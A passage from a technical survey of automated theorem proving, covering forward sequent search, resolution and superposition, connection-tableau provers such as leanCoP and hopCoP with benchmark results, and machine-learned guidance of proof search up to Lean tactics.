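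Pfenning describes the method for LJ. A sequent Γ ⇒ C now lists only assumptions that the proof has used. A rule with two premises combines their assumptions and merges duplicates, and the program can stop when it derives a sequent from which the goal follows by weakening. Here is Pfenning's example, with the goal a→(b→c) ⇒ (a∧b)→c:

1. a ⇒ a  (axiom)
2. b ⇒ b  (axiom)
3. c ⇒ c  (axiom)
4. a∧b ⇒ a  (left rule for ∧, from 1)
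5. a∧b ⇒ b  (left rule for ∧, from 2)
6. a∧b, b→c ⇒ c  (left rule for →, from 5 and 3)
7. a∧b, a→(b→c) ⇒ c  (left rule for →, from 4 and 6)
8. a→(b→c) ⇒ (a∧b)→c  (right rule for →, from 7)

The left rule for ∧ here is Gentzen's, which keeps only one half of the conjunction. A forward search doesn't have to choose which half, because it can derive both lines 4 and 5. The program never backtracks, because a new sequent doesn't invalidate an old one.

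Forward search derives many sequents it doesn't need. From lines 1 and 6, for example, it can also derive a, a∧b, a→(b→c) ⇒ c, which is line 7 with an unnecessary assumption. Line 7 subsumes this sequent, meaning the sequent follows from it by weakening, so the program discards the sequent. When a new sequent subsumes an older one, the program can delete the older one. In propositional logic, the subformula property allows only finitely many sequents, so a program that discards subsumed sequents eventually runs out of new ones. If it has not reached the goal by then, the goal has no proof.

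With quantifiers, the program uses unification to match sequents with the premises of rules. Let F be ∀x (P(x)→P(g(x))), and let the goal be P(c), F ⇒ P(g(g(c))). Leaving out the separate steps for ∀, the derivation is:

1. P(g(x)) ⇒ P(g(x))  (axiom)
2. P(c) ⇒ P(c)  (axiom)
3. P(g(x)), F ⇒ P(g(g(x)))  (from 1 and a copy of 1 with g(x) for x)
4. P(c), F ⇒ P(g(g(c)))  (from 2 and 3, with c for x)

Line 3 holds for every x, so the program can use it with x = c here and with another value elsewhere. This avoids the conflicts between branches that metavariables cause in backward search. A sequent can now also subsume its instances, so the program would discard P(g(c)), F ⇒ P(g(g(c))) if it already had line 3.

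First-order search also needs factoring, a rule that unifies two assumptions and merges them. An example is the goal ⇒ ∃x (P(x)→(P(x)∧P(c))). The program can derive P(x), P(c) ⇒ P(x)∧P(c), but the right rule for → removes only one of the assumptions. Factoring sets x to c and leaves P(c) ⇒ P(c)∧P(c), from which the goal follows.

Focusing reduces the number of sequents further. For the eight-line example, Pfenning first applies the invertible rules to the goal, which leaves a→(b→c), a, b ⇒ c. Since these assumptions are available throughout the proof, we don't need to write them. The focused search then has two axioms, ⇒ a and ⇒ b, and one synthetic rule that derives ⇒ c from them, so the whole proof takes one step.

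### Resolution

Resolution is also a forward method, but it works with clauses, which are disjunctions of literals. The program negates the goal, replaces existential quantifiers with Skolem terms, and turns the result and the assumptions into a set of clauses whose variables stand for any object. It then tries to derive a contradiction. Its main rule is:

from L∨C and ¬L′∨D infer σ(C∨D),

where σ is the most general solution that makes L and L′ identical. A factoring rule merges two literals in the same clause after unification. The search succeeds when it reaches the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true.

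We can write any clause as a sequent by putting its negated atoms on the left. The clause ¬a∨¬b∨c becomes a, b ⇒ c, and the empty clause becomes the empty sequent. A resolution step then applies Gentzen's version of the cut rule to an atomic formula. The program doesn't have to invent the cut formula, because it is an atom that two existing clauses share. But cuts on atoms cannot replace lemmas with quantifiers, which is why resolution needs so many clauses for Orevkov's sixth formula.

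For the example above, the clauses in sequent form are a, b ⇒ c for the assumption and ⇒ a, ⇒ b and c ⇒ for the negated goal. We can resolve a, b ⇒ c with ⇒ a to get b ⇒ c, then with ⇒ b to get ⇒ c, and then with c ⇒ to get the empty clause. We could remove the three atoms in any of six orders. A program that tries them all can derive seven different clauses, including the empty one, so resolution has the same problem with independent steps as sequent search.

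John Alan Robinson's hyperresolution avoids much of this. It resolves all the negated atoms in a clause in one step, using only partners that have none. In the example, it goes directly from a, b ⇒ c to ⇒ c, and then to the empty clause.

### Focusing as a resolution strategy

The hyperresolution step that derives ⇒ c from ⇒ a, ⇒ b and a, b ⇒ c corresponds to the synthetic rule for (a∧b)→c with positive atoms, since both add c once a and b are available. Burel proved that this correspondence holds in general. Some resolution strategies select certain literals in a clause and require the program to resolve all of them at once. In a focused proof, these correspond to the literals whose branches must close immediately. Burel's main theorem states that a set of clauses has a cut-free focused proof of contradiction exactly when resolution with the same selection derives the empty clause.

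Ordinary focusing with positive atoms therefore corresponds to hyperresolution. With negative atoms it corresponds to the mirror image of hyperresolution, which resolves all the unnegated atoms of a clause at once. The completeness of LKF gives a new proof that hyperresolution is complete, without the usual construction of an interpretation. The correspondence also holds for incomplete strategies, where the focused calculus and resolution fail on the same sets of clauses.

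The focused proof can still be much larger than the resolution proof, as Burel notes, because it has no cuts.

Focused calculi can also imitate other methods. The thesis *Automated reasoning techniques as proof-search in sequent calculus* shows this for connection tableaux and for DPLL, a procedure that tests propositional formulas by splitting on whether a letter is true or false. It shows that focused search can follow each step of DPLL and be as efficient.

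### Superposition

Many problems involve equations. A resolution prover can treat "=" as an ordinary predicate if we add axioms such as x = y ∧ P(x) → P(y), but these axioms resolve with almost every clause. For example, the prover could endlessly derive P(f(a, e)), P(f(f(a, e), e)) and so on from f(x, e) = x and P(a).

Superposition builds the replacement of equals by equals into a rule:

from C ∨ s = t and D ∨ K[s′] infer σ(C ∨ D ∨ K[t]).

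Here K[s′] is a literal that contains the term s′, which must not be a variable, and σ is the most general unifier of s and s′. A fixed ordering of terms also prevents the program from replacing a term with a larger one. With the equation f(x, e) = x, it can turn P(f(a, e)) into P(a), but not the reverse. The same ordering limits which literals of a clause the program may use in resolution. After unification, a superposition step amounts to two cuts with the valid sequent s = t, K[s] ⇒ K[t].

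Vampire and E, two of the leading provers for classical first-order logic, are based on superposition. Focusing is more common in logics where problems are harder to convert to clauses. Burel lists focused provers for linear, intuitionistic and modal logic.

### Results of prover competitions

The main comparison of such programs is the annual CADE ATP System Competition (CASC), which draws its problems from the public TPTP library and ranks provers by how many they solve with an acceptable proof within a time limit. TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition* lists the winners since 1996, and a version of Vampire has won the division for first-order theorems every year since 2002.

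In 2025 Vampire won all eight divisions, which no system had done before, according to CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025). These are some of the scores that TPTP published for the 500 first-order theorems:

| Prover | Main method | Without equality (of 100) | With equality (of 400) | Total solved | With proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
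| Vampire 5.0 | superposition | 91 | 364 | 455 | 455 |
| E 3.3.0 | superposition | 76 | 288 | 364 | 364 |
| iProver 3.9.3 | instantiation and superposition | 75 | 292 | 367 | 278 |
| Connect++ 0.6.1 | connection tableaux | 43 | 59 | 102 | 102 |

Vampire solved 91% of the problems with equality and 91% of those without it. Connect++, which searches backward from the goal, solved only 15% of the problems with equality and 43% of those without it. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the treatment of equations, although the two groups of problems may differ in other ways. The scores also reflect engineering. Vampire tries many preset strategies on each problem, chosen by its developers to complement one another. TPTP's *Entrants' System Descriptions* describes Connect++ as at an early stage of development. Vampire's lead is much smaller on some kinds of problem. On 1,000 problems generated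 by Sledgehammer, a tool that passes goals from the proof assistant Isabelle to automated provers, Vampire solved 434 and E solved 429.

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon on 27 July. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that Vampire again won every category, and FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) reports wins in "every theorem proving category". TU Wien Informatics, a faculty, and FORSYTE, a research group, both help to develop Vampire.

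## Connection tableaux

A backward search in a sequent calculus can use any assumption at any time, so with a thousand assumptions most steps may have nothing to do with the goal. A connection tableau is a tree-shaped proof in which every new clause must contain a literal that contradicts the one directly above it. Each such step closes a branch at once, and the search skips assumptions that connect to nothing in the tree. However, the search can get stuck, and the provers in this section differ mainly in what they do when that happens.

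### The three rules

Like resolution provers, most connection provers negate the goal and look for a contradiction among clauses, which are disjunctions of literals. Rømming, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Connection-Tableau Construction*, use these four as an example:

1. P ∨ R
2. ¬P ∨ Q(x)
3. ¬P ∨ ¬Q(c)
4. ¬R

Clause 4 makes R false, so P must be true by clause 1. Clauses 2 and 3 then make Q(c) both true and false.

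Each branch of the tableau represents a case in which all the literals on it are true. A branch closes when two of its literals contradict each other, and the last literal of an open branch is a goal. There are three rules:

- Start: choose a clause and make each of its literals a goal.
- Extension: choose a goal L and a clause with a literal that contradicts L after unification. Attach all the literals of the clause below L. The branch with the contradicting literal closes, and the other literals become new goals.
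- Reduction: close a goal that contradicts a literal higher up on its branch after unification.

The program renames the variables each time it uses a clause. Once it gives a variable a value, the value applies to the whole tree. Here is a closed tableau for the four clauses:

| Step | Goals still open |
|---|---|
| Start with P∨R | P and R |
| Extend P with ¬P∨Q(x) | Q(x), below P; and R |
| Extend Q(x) with ¬P∨¬Q(c), setting x to c | ¬P, below P and Q(c); and R |
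| Reduce ¬P against the P above it | R |
| Extend R with ¬R | none |

Requiring every added clause to connect to the literal above it does not make any theorem unprovable. According to *Interpolation with Automated First-Order Reasoning* (2025), any set of clauses that has a closed tableau also has one that meets this requirement.

### The same proof in LK

A closed connection tableau is a compact way to write a cut-free LK proof. Otten (2010), in *Restricting backtracking in connection calculi*, explains the correspondence. The literals on a branch are the literals in the current sequent, a connection is an axiom, and using a second copy of a clause is a contraction. In the third step above, for example, the branch contains P and Q(c). If we leave out the clauses, which stay on the left throughout, the sequent is P, Q(c) ⇒. The left rule for ∨, applied backward to ¬P∨¬Q(c), gives two premises:

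1. P, Q(c), ¬P ⇒
2. P, Q(c), ¬Q(c) ⇒

Moving the negated formulas across the arrow turns these into P, Q(c) ⇒ P and P, Q(c) ⇒ Q(c), which are axioms apart from weakening. The first premise corresponds to the reduction step and the second to the extension step. A connection prover may split a clause only if one of the resulting premises closes immediately against the current goal, whereas an ordinary sequent prover could have split any clause here.

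Since the proof has no cuts, it can be much longer than a proof with lemmas. Bibel (2023), in *Comparison of Proof Methods*, regards this as a serious disadvantage compared with resolution, where each derived clause is a small lemma that the program can reuse. Bibel also describes a richer connection calculus that can imitate resolution with only a linear increase in proof length, but most implemented connection provers do not use it.

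### leanCoP

The best-known connection prover is leanCoP, a Prolog program by Jens Otten. According to *20 Years of leanCoP*, it began as teaching material in November 1999, when Otten took over a lecture on the connection calculus while Bibel was out of town. The core of the first version is 333 bytes, slightly smaller than leanTAP. The core of version 2.0 is 555 bytes and closes a list of goals as follows.

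1. If the list is empty, succeed.
2. If any goal in the list already occurs higher up on the branch, fail.
3. Take the first goal, L. If the program has already closed an identical goal that it can reuse here, L is closed.
4. If a literal on the branch contradicts L after unification, close L by reduction.
5. Find a clause with a literal that contradicts L after unification. If the clause contains variables, check that the branch is shorter than the current limit. Then add L to the branch and close the clause's other literals by the same procedure.
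6. Record L as closed and continue with the rest of the list.

Steps 3 to 5 are alternatives. Prolog tries them in this order and returns to the next one if something fails later.

Step 2 enforces regularity, the condition that no literal may occur twice on a branch. In the example, the goal ¬P could also connect to the P in P∨R, but this would put a second P below the first, which adds nothing to the branch.

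Step 3 is the lemma rule. If clause 4 were ¬R∨P instead of ¬R, the last extension would leave P as a new goal below R. leanCoP has already closed P, and everything above the earlier P is also above the new one, so the same subproof would work again. The lemma rule lets leanCoP close the new goal without repeating that subproof.

leanCoP uses iterative deepening, with a limit on the length of a branch. If the search fails without ever reaching the limit, a higher limit would not help, so the program stops and reports that there is no proof. Clauses without variables are exempt from the limit, which makes leanCoP a decision procedure for propositional logic.

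Otten and Bibel (2003) tested the first version of leanCoP on 2,200 problems from the TPTP library. With up to 300 seconds per problem, leanCoP solved 750, leanTAP 137, and the resolution prover Otter 1,602. The problems were already in clause form, which suits leanCoP better than leanTAP. leanCoP did badly on problems that contain only equations, because it has no special rule for equality and needs extra axioms instead.

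### How the search gets stuck

Connection tableaux are not confluent. Closing one branch can give a shared variable a value that makes another branch impossible to close, even though the clauses contradict each other. Färber (2021), in *A Curiously Effective Backtracking Strategy for Connection Tableaux*, gives an example with six clauses:

1. p(x) ∨ q(x)
2. ¬p(y) ∨ r(y)
3. ¬p(z)
4. ¬r(a)
5. ¬r(b)
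6. ¬q(c)

Suppose the program starts with clause 1 and extends p(x) with clause 2, so x and y must have the same value. It then closes r(y) with clause 4, which sets both variables to a. The remaining goal, q(a), cannot be closed because the only clause with ¬q is ¬q(c).

An ordinary tableau could recover by adding a fresh copy of clause 1 to the stuck branch and using c. The connection rule forbids this step because clause 1 contains nothing that contradicts q(a), so the program has to undo earlier steps. It first tries r(b) in place of r(a) and gets stuck at q(b). It then goes back to p(x) and connects it to clause 3. This leaves x without a value, so q(x) can close against ¬q(c).

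The program never has to backtrack over which goal to work on next, since it must close all of them anyway. It may have to backtrack over the start clause, even in propositional logic, because the clause it picked may not be part of the contradiction. When the clauses contain variables, it must also backtrack over branches it has already closed, since closing them differently may give the variables values that allow the remaining branches to close. This last kind of backtracking can take up most of the search.

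### Restricted backtracking

Otten examined how often backtracking is needed. leanCoP had found proofs for 1,256 of 5,051 TPTP problems, with 21,888 steps in total. In 89% of these steps, the proof used the first alternative that closed the goal. Otten therefore changed leanCoP to discard the remaining alternatives for a goal once it has closed that goal. The change requires a single cut, a built-in Prolog command that removes alternatives.

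On one TPTP problem about reasoning agents, the restricted search reduced the number of steps from 312,831 to 427 and the time from 84 seconds to less than 0.3. But it is incomplete. It fails on Färber's example because, after closing p(x) by way of r(a), it can no longer try clause 3. Of Otten's 374 proofs that had used a later alternative somewhere, the restricted search found another proof for 218 of the problems and failed on 156. It also solved 330 problems that the full search had not. To limit the losses, leanCoP's first strategy uses the restricted search up to a branch length of 7 and then restarts with the full search.

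Färber found a less drastic restriction while writing meanCoP, a faster version of leanCoP written in Rust. When meanCoP has closed a goal, it discards the alternatives inside the subproof but can still close the goal by starting with a different extension step. In the example, it skips r(b), tries clause 3 and finds the proof.

Färber compared the strategies on several benchmarks. All those in the table below except TPTP come from the Mizar Mathematical Library, a large collection of mathematics written for a proof-checking program. MPTP2078 has 2,078 problems in two versions. The "bushy" version gives the prover only the facts that the Mizar proof needs, and the "chainy" version gives it everything stated earlier in the collection. Miz40 has 32,524 problems that at least one automated prover had already solved, each with only the facts that provers needed. Each run lasted up to 10 seconds.

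| Prover and backtracking | TPTP (7,492 problems) | Bushy | Chainy | Miz40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meanCoP, full | 1,731 | 546 | 208 | 9,247 |
| meanCoP, restricted | 1,988 | 730 | 341 | 13,562 |
| meanCoP, less restricted | 2,126 | 850 | 294 | 16,135 |
| Vampire 4.0 (superposition) | 4,404 | 1,253 | 656 | 30,341 |

The less restricted version did better on three of the four benchmarks because it kept more of the proofs. On the bushy problems, it found the same proof as the full search for 66.5% of the problems the full search solved, compared with 46.7% for the stricter version. The stricter version did better on the chainy problems, where each goal comes with many irrelevant facts and the search has far more alternatives to discard.

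Vampire solved the most problems on all four benchmarks, but it was slower to start. In the first 10 milliseconds of each run, meanCoP proved 428 bushy problems and Vampire proved one. Vampire caught up after about 50 milliseconds.

### Learning from dead ends

Rawson, Eisenhofer and Kovács (2026), in *Constraint Learning for Non-Confluent Proof Search*, reduce backtracking without giving up completeness. Their prover, hopCoP, works out why a tableau is stuck and avoids repeating the same mistake. They explain the method with a set of seven clauses, six of which matter here:

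1. P(x) ∨ Q(y) ∨ R(x,y) ∨ P(z)
2. ¬P(w) ∨ S
3. ¬S ∨ ¬P(c)
4. ¬Q(d)
5. ¬R(v,c)
6. ¬R(d,v)

The program starts with clause 1. It extends P(x) with clause 2, extends S with clause 3, and reduces ¬P(c) against P(x), which sets x to c. It then closes Q(y) with clause 4, which sets y to d, and closes P(z) without affecting x or y. The last goal is now R(c,d). Clause 5 connects only if y is c, and clause 6 only if x is d, so the tableau is stuck. Either clause would have connected at the start, when x and y had no values.

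If the program closed P(z) last, ordinary backtracking would try every other way of closing P(z) and arrive at R(c,d) each time. hopCoP does not backtrack this way.

1. For each step that could have closed the goal before the variables had values, it finds the values that now prevent it. Here y = d blocks clause 5, and x = c blocks clause 6.
2. It combines these reasons into a constraint: if R(x,y) is at this place in the tree, x = c and y = d must not both hold.
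3. It stores the constraint and undoes steps until the tableau no longer violates it. This can take it back past many irrelevant choices at once, which is known as backjumping.
4. From then on, it refuses any step that would violate a stored constraint. If such refusals leave another goal with no possible step, the stored constraints become part of the reason for the new dead end.

To find the values responsible for a blocked connection, hopCoP first unifies the two literals as if no variable had a value. It then adds the current values one at a time until one causes a conflict. It keeps that value, removes the others and repeats this until the kept values alone block the connection.

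The constraint in the example means that no closed tableau within the current limit can have this combination. It does not mean that R(c,d) is false. If hopCoP learns an empty constraint, which every tableau violates, then there is no closed tableau within the limit. hopCoP then raises the limit and discards the constraints, some of which may have depended on the old limit.

Rawson and colleagues prove that this search finds a closed tableau whenever one exists within the limit. There are only finitely many tableaux, each dead end rules out at least one of them, and no constraint rules out a closed tableau.

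The same group had first tried using a SAT solver for the search. A SAT solver is a program that looks for an interpretation satisfying a set of propositional clauses, and it already learns from dead ends in a similar way. *Finding Connections via Satisfiability Solving* (Eisenhofer, Rawson and Kovács, 2026) encodes the rules for building a proof as propositional clauses, so that a satisfying interpretation describes a finished proof. The group's best version solved 1,272 of 6,468 TPTP problems, while meanCoP with full backtracking solved 1,972. The solver spent time on partial proofs that could never be joined to the goal, and what it learned about one copy of a clause did not carry over to other copies. These weaknesses led the group to build constraint learning into the tableau search itself.

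Rawson and colleagues compared hopCoP with meanCoP on PUZ005-1, a TPTP puzzle whose first proof appears at depth 8. A prover with full backtracking must first rule out depths 1 to 7. The table gives the number of extension steps this took at the later depths.

| Depth | meanCoP, full backtracking | hopCoP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 108 | 495 |
| 5 | 535 | 2,309 |
| 6 | 9,963 | 10,066 |
| 7 | 6,445,008 | 48,517 |

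At small depths, hopCoP needs more steps than meanCoP, partly because it has no lemma rule. At depth 7, meanCoP needs over 130 times as many steps as hopCoP. Each step takes longer in hopCoP because it has to compute reasons and check stored constraints, which can number in the millions. Rawson and colleagues therefore also counted the problems each prover solved in 10 seconds. They added M2k, a subset of Miz40, to the benchmarks.

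| Benchmark | meanCoP, full | meanCoP, restricted | hopCoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2k | 795 | 878 | 1,050 |
| Miz40 | 7,592 | 9,748 | 13,040 |
| MPTP2078, bushy | 480 | 562 | 589 |
| MPTP2078, chainy | 157 | 337 | 203 |
| TPTP | 3,578 | 3,283 | 4,026 |

hopCoP beat the full search on every benchmark, so the reduction in backtracking was worth the slower steps. It also beat the restricted search everywhere except on the chainy problems. This does not make it the stronger prover overall. Rawson and colleagues switched off meanCoP's reordering of clauses to make the two programs more alike, and they make no claim about which is stronger. In Färber's own tests, on different hardware but with the same time limit, the best version of meanCoP solved 16,135 Miz40 problems and 850 bushy ones.

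One weakness of the method is that each constraint refers to a particular place in the tree. If the same situation arises elsewhere, hopCoP has to learn the constraint again.

### Keeping the clauses and discarding the tableau

A failed tableau can also contribute to a proof. SATCoP, a prover Michael Rawson and Giles Reger introduced in 2021, collects the clauses that appear in its tableaux. It fills in the values found so far, replaces any remaining variables with a constant, and passes the resulting ground (variable-free) clauses to a SAT solver. In Färber's example, the first dead end would contribute p(a)∨q(a), ¬p(a)∨r(a) and ¬r(a).

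Each ground clause is an instance of an input clause, so if the ground clauses contradict each other, the input clauses do too. The prover can therefore stop when the solver finds such a contradiction, even if no tableau has closed. By Herbrand's theorem, contradictory ground instances exist whenever the input clauses contradict each other.

SATCoP still backtracks through its tableaux. SATResetCoP, which Fixman, Rømming and Holden (2026) present in *Reset Early, Reset Often, Eliminate Models*, discards the tableau at a dead end and keeps only the ground clauses. If the failed attempt produced new ones, the prover passes them to the solver and starts a new tableau with the same depth limit. If not, it raises the limit by one and starts again. It shuffles the available clauses so that attempts differ. As long as the ground clauses are consistent, the solver has an interpretation that satisfies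 them, and the prover prefers extension steps whose connecting literal is true in it.

Fixman and colleagues tested the idea on 16,594 TPTP problems and the 2,078 bushy problems, with a limit of 120 seconds or a million steps. They wrote all the provers in Python on the same code base, so the baselines are imitations of leanCoP and SATCoP.

| Prover | TPTP | MPTP2078, bushy | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
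| leanCoP-style, restricted backtracking | 1,923 | 413 | 2,336 |
| SATCoP-style | 2,509 | 549 | 3,058 |
| SATResetCoP | 2,971 | 616 | 3,587 |

The shared code makes it likely that the differences come from the strategies, but the totals don't show how SATResetCoP would compare with the faster original programs. To check for bugs, Fixman and colleagues also checked SATResetCoP's results on the 2,199 TPTP problems known to have no proof. It reported no proofs for any of them.

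SATResetCoP is incomplete, because it may discard a tableau that needed only a few more choices to close. It failed on 136 TPTP problems and 44 bushy problems that the SATCoP-style prover solved, but it solved 598 TPTP problems and 111 bushy problems that the SATCoP-style prover did not. Resetting helps when short attempts produce the necessary ground clauses and hurts when those clauses appear only after many steps in one tableau. Fixman and colleagues suggest running SATResetCoP first and switching to an ordinary connection search after a fixed time, or once attempts stop producing new clauses.

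## Learned models that guide the search

leanCoP tries clauses in the order in which the input lists them, whatever the problem is about. A model trained on earlier proofs can replace this fixed order with a guess about which step is most likely to lead to a proof.

### Search as a sequence of decisions

Rømming and colleagues treat connection search as a series of decisions. The state is the partial tableau, including the values its variables have so far. The actions are the steps the calculus permits in that state: start, extension, reduction and lemma steps, and the removal of an earlier step. A policy is any procedure that chooses the next action. It may keep a memory, such as a list of untried alternatives or a depth limit. For example, leanCoP is a policy that keeps a stack of alternatives and always takes the first.

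Every permitted action turns a correct partial tableau into another correct one, so any closed tableau that a policy reaches is a proof, even if the policy chose every step at random. A bad policy can still waste any amount of time, for example by extending one branch forever.

This guarantee assumes that the program implements the rules correctly. *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (Zombori, Urban and Brown, 2020) describes a learning prover, plCoP, and a separate checker that exposed bugs during development. The checker confirms that each clause in a proof is an instance of an input clause, then uses a SAT solver to confirm that the instances cannot all be true.

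### Learning from Monte Carlo tree search

*Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) describes rlCoP, a prover built on mlCoP, an OCaml version of leanCoP. rlCoP replaces iterative deepening with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go.

1. From the current tableau, follow the most promising steps until they lead to a tableau that the search has not seen before.
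2. Estimate how likely this new tableau is to lead to a proof, and credit the estimate to every step on the way.
3. After 2,000 such runs, commit to one step and start again from the tableau it produces.

The most promising step is the one with the highest value of

w/n + c·p·√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the search has tried the step, w is the total credit from those tries, and N is the number of visits to the tableau where the choice arises. The number p is the probability that a learned model gives the step. The first term favours steps that have done well so far. The second favours steps that the model recommends or that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

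At first p is the same for every step, and the estimate in line 2 depends only on the number of open goals. After each round of proof attempts, rlCoP trains two models on the records of its own searches. One predicts which steps the search will favour, and the other predicts whether a tableau will lead to a proof. Both consist of decision trees, which are fast to evaluate.

Kaliszyk and colleagues first tested rlCoP on the 2,003 problems of M2k, with 200,000 inferences per problem. They trained the learned versions for up to 20 rounds, and the table gives results from each version's best round.

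| Prover | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Random steps | 434 |
| Tree search without learning | 770 |
| mlCoP | 876 |
| rlCoP, learning only to evaluate tableaux | 856 |
| rlCoP, learning only to choose steps | 1,087 |
| rlCoP, learning both | 1,235 |

In this test rlCoP learned from the same problems it had to solve. For a stricter test, Kaliszyk and colleagues trained it on 29,272 problems from Miz40 and tried it on the other 3,252. It proved 1,624 of these, 42% more than mlCoP's 1,143. An inference takes about four times as long in rlCoP because the program has to run its models. But extra time would probably not have helped mlCoP much, since it proved only 1,034 of the M2k problems even with twenty times as many inferences.

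plCoP improved on these results mainly by changing the training data. When an attempt fails, the step that the search tried most often may simply be its most frequent mistake, so plCoP learns to choose steps only from attempts that found a proof. It also learns from every step of the proof, whereas rlCoP skipped those to which it had not formally committed. In ten rounds on M2k, these two changes raised plCoP's best result from 959 problems to 1,254. Zombori and colleagues also added a rule for rewriting with equations, without removing the equality axioms that it duplicates, and left it to the model to learn when the rule is worth using. With all the changes and twenty rounds, plCoP proved 1,450 M2k problems.

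On the bushy version of MPTP2078, again with 200,000 inferences, leanCoP proved 612 problems, rlCoP 763 and plCoP 854. The superposition prover E proved 998 in its strongest setting. Unlike rlCoP and plCoP, E had not learned from earlier attempts on these problems.

### Formulas as graphs

The decision trees in rlCoP and plCoP describe a formula mainly by short sequences of its symbols. This works well for symbols that mean the same thing in every problem. But converting formulas to clauses creates Skolem functions and other new symbols whose names mean nothing outside the problem. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2019) reports that such symbols make up almost 40% of the symbols in one large set of Mizar problems.

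Olšák and colleagues turned the clauses into a graph, with a node for each clause, term and symbol but leaving out the names, and trained a graph neural network on it. Such a network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the numbers at neighbouring nodes. After one round of learning, a prover guided by this network solved 1,322 unseen test problems, compared with 908 for rlCoP under the same limits. They also trained the network to guess the missing names from the graph alone, and its first guess was right for 70% of the symbols in the test conjectures. Some of its mistakes were reasonable. In one theorem, its second guess swapped union and intersection, which obey mirror-image laws, and the result was also a theorem.

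A better model of formulas does not automatically make a better prover. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (Zombori, Urban and Olšák, 2021) reports that plCoP solved 1,050 M2k problems with a graph network, compared with 1,171 with decision trees. The network was overconfident. When it gives a step a probability close to 0, the tree search almost never tries that step, even if the step it rates most likely keeps failing. Penalizing overconfidence during training raised the network's result to 1,228. With rlCoP's limits, the corrected version proved 1,907 of the 3,252 unseen Miz40 problems, compared with rlCoP's 1,624.

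Another experiment kept the network's ranking of the steps but replaced its probabilities with fixed ones spread about as evenly as the originals. The prover still solved 1,154 M2k problems. Most of the benefit therefore came from putting the steps in the right order and spreading the tries widely enough, and the exact probabilities mattered less.

### Imitating finished proofs

In August 2026 Rømming and colleagues tested a simpler kind of guidance, in which a network picks each step directly, without thousands of trial runs. The network learns by imitation:

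1. leanCoP attempts every problem.
2. For each proof it finds, the program lists the steps that built the closed tableau and discards everything else the search tried. It then replays these steps from an empty tableau. Each one yields a training example that pairs a partial tableau with the correct next step.
3. The network learns to give the recorded steps a high probability.
4. The new policy attempts every problem, its proofs join the training data, and a fresh network learns from the larger collection. This happens five times.

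For example, the five-step tableau in the previous section would yield five training examples, however often leanCoP had backtracked before finding it. These examples contain no mistakes, so they don't show the network when to undo a step.

The network scores each possible step using a graph that combines the clauses with the current tableau. A symbol's node records only whether it is a predicate, function or constant and how many arguments it takes, and a variable's node records nothing, so renaming every symbol in a problem would not change any score. Edges connect each literal to its clause and to the literals it might contradict, each term to its arguments, and each goal to the goals above it. After four rounds of updates, the network computes a step's score from the numbers for the goal and for the literal that the step would connect to it. The clause part of the graph stays the same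 throughout the search, so the program processes it only once.

Rømming and colleagues compared three policies, which leave more and more to the network:

- The depth-limited policy keeps leanCoP's stack of alternatives and its iterative deepening. The network only decides which alternative to try first for the current goal.
- The depth-first policy keeps the stack but has no depth limit.
- The memoryless policy has neither. The network can work on any goal or undo any earlier step.

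These results are for the bushy version of MPTP2078, with restricted backtracking for leanCoP. "Gained" and "lost" are relative to leanCoP, and the average number of steps covers only successful runs.

| Policy | Solved | Gained | Lost | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leanCoP | 281 | | | 188.4 |
| Depth-limited | 345 | 65 | 1 | 155.0 |
| Depth-first | 396 | 118 | 3 | 26.6 |
| Memoryless | 339 | 59 | 1 | 11.3 |

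The depth-first policy solved the most problems. It can backtrack systematically without repeating the same early steps at every new depth limit. The memoryless policy had the shortest searches, but it has to choose when to undo a step, and the training data contains no examples of this. It was also the most sensitive to incomplete training. When Rømming and colleagues stopped training earlier, it failed to prove 27 of the problems that leanCoP had proved, instead of one.

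They also ran the early-stopped policies on M2k and TPTP and with other leanCoP settings, fifteen combinations in all. The best learned policy beat leanCoP in all fifteen, by up to 46%, but the memoryless policy did worse than leanCoP in eight.

These gains come from very short searches. Each run could take at most 1,000 steps, whereas leanCoP had solved 612 of the same MPTP2078 problems with 200,000 inferences. The learned policies may lose some of their advantage when leanCoP can try more alternatives. The step limit also doesn't account for the time the network takes to score steps, although each run was limited to 120 seconds. All the policies attempted the same problems in every round, so the final totals include problems whose proofs were already in the training data. But when a policy first solved each additional problem, it had not seen a proof of it.

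Rømming and colleagues left out superposition provers such as Vampire and E because they wanted to measure the effect of learning alone, without differences in calculus or programming language. The study therefore does not show whether a learned connection prover can compete with the strongest provers.

### Goals and tactics in a proof assistant

Even a perfect policy for connection tableaux could find only cut-free proofs, which may be far too long. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle allow lemmas, and language models can now write proofs in them. A proof assistant shows the user what remains to be proved, with the hypotheses above a line and the conclusion below it:

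```
h₁ : p ∨ q
h₂ : ¬p
──────────
q
```

This is the sequent p∨q, ¬p ⇒ q. (Lean prints ⊢ before the conclusion instead of a line.) There is only one conclusion, as in LJ, but users can still prove classical theorems by taking the excluded middle as an axiom.

The user works on a goal by typing a tactic, a command that replaces the goal with zero or more subgoals that together imply it. A tactic is therefore an inference rule applied backward. Some basic Lean tactics correspond directly to sequent rules:

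| Tactic | Sequent rule | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| `intro h`, for the goal A→B | right rule for → | Γ, A ⇒ B |
| `constructor`, for the goal A∧B | right rule for ∧ | Γ ⇒ A and Γ ⇒ B |
| `cases h`, where h is A∨B | left rule for ∨ | Γ, A ⇒ C and Γ, B ⇒ C |
| `use t`, for the goal ∃x A(x) | right rule for ∃ | Γ ⇒ A(t) |
| `exact h`, where h is the goal | axiom | none |

Other tactics do much more in one step. For example, `simp` simplifies a goal with many library equations. A connection prover can list every permitted step, but a language model has to write the tactic as text, which may contain a syntax error or name a theorem that doesn't exist. Lean rejects such tactics, and its kernel checks any completed proof, so here too a bad suggestion only wastes time.

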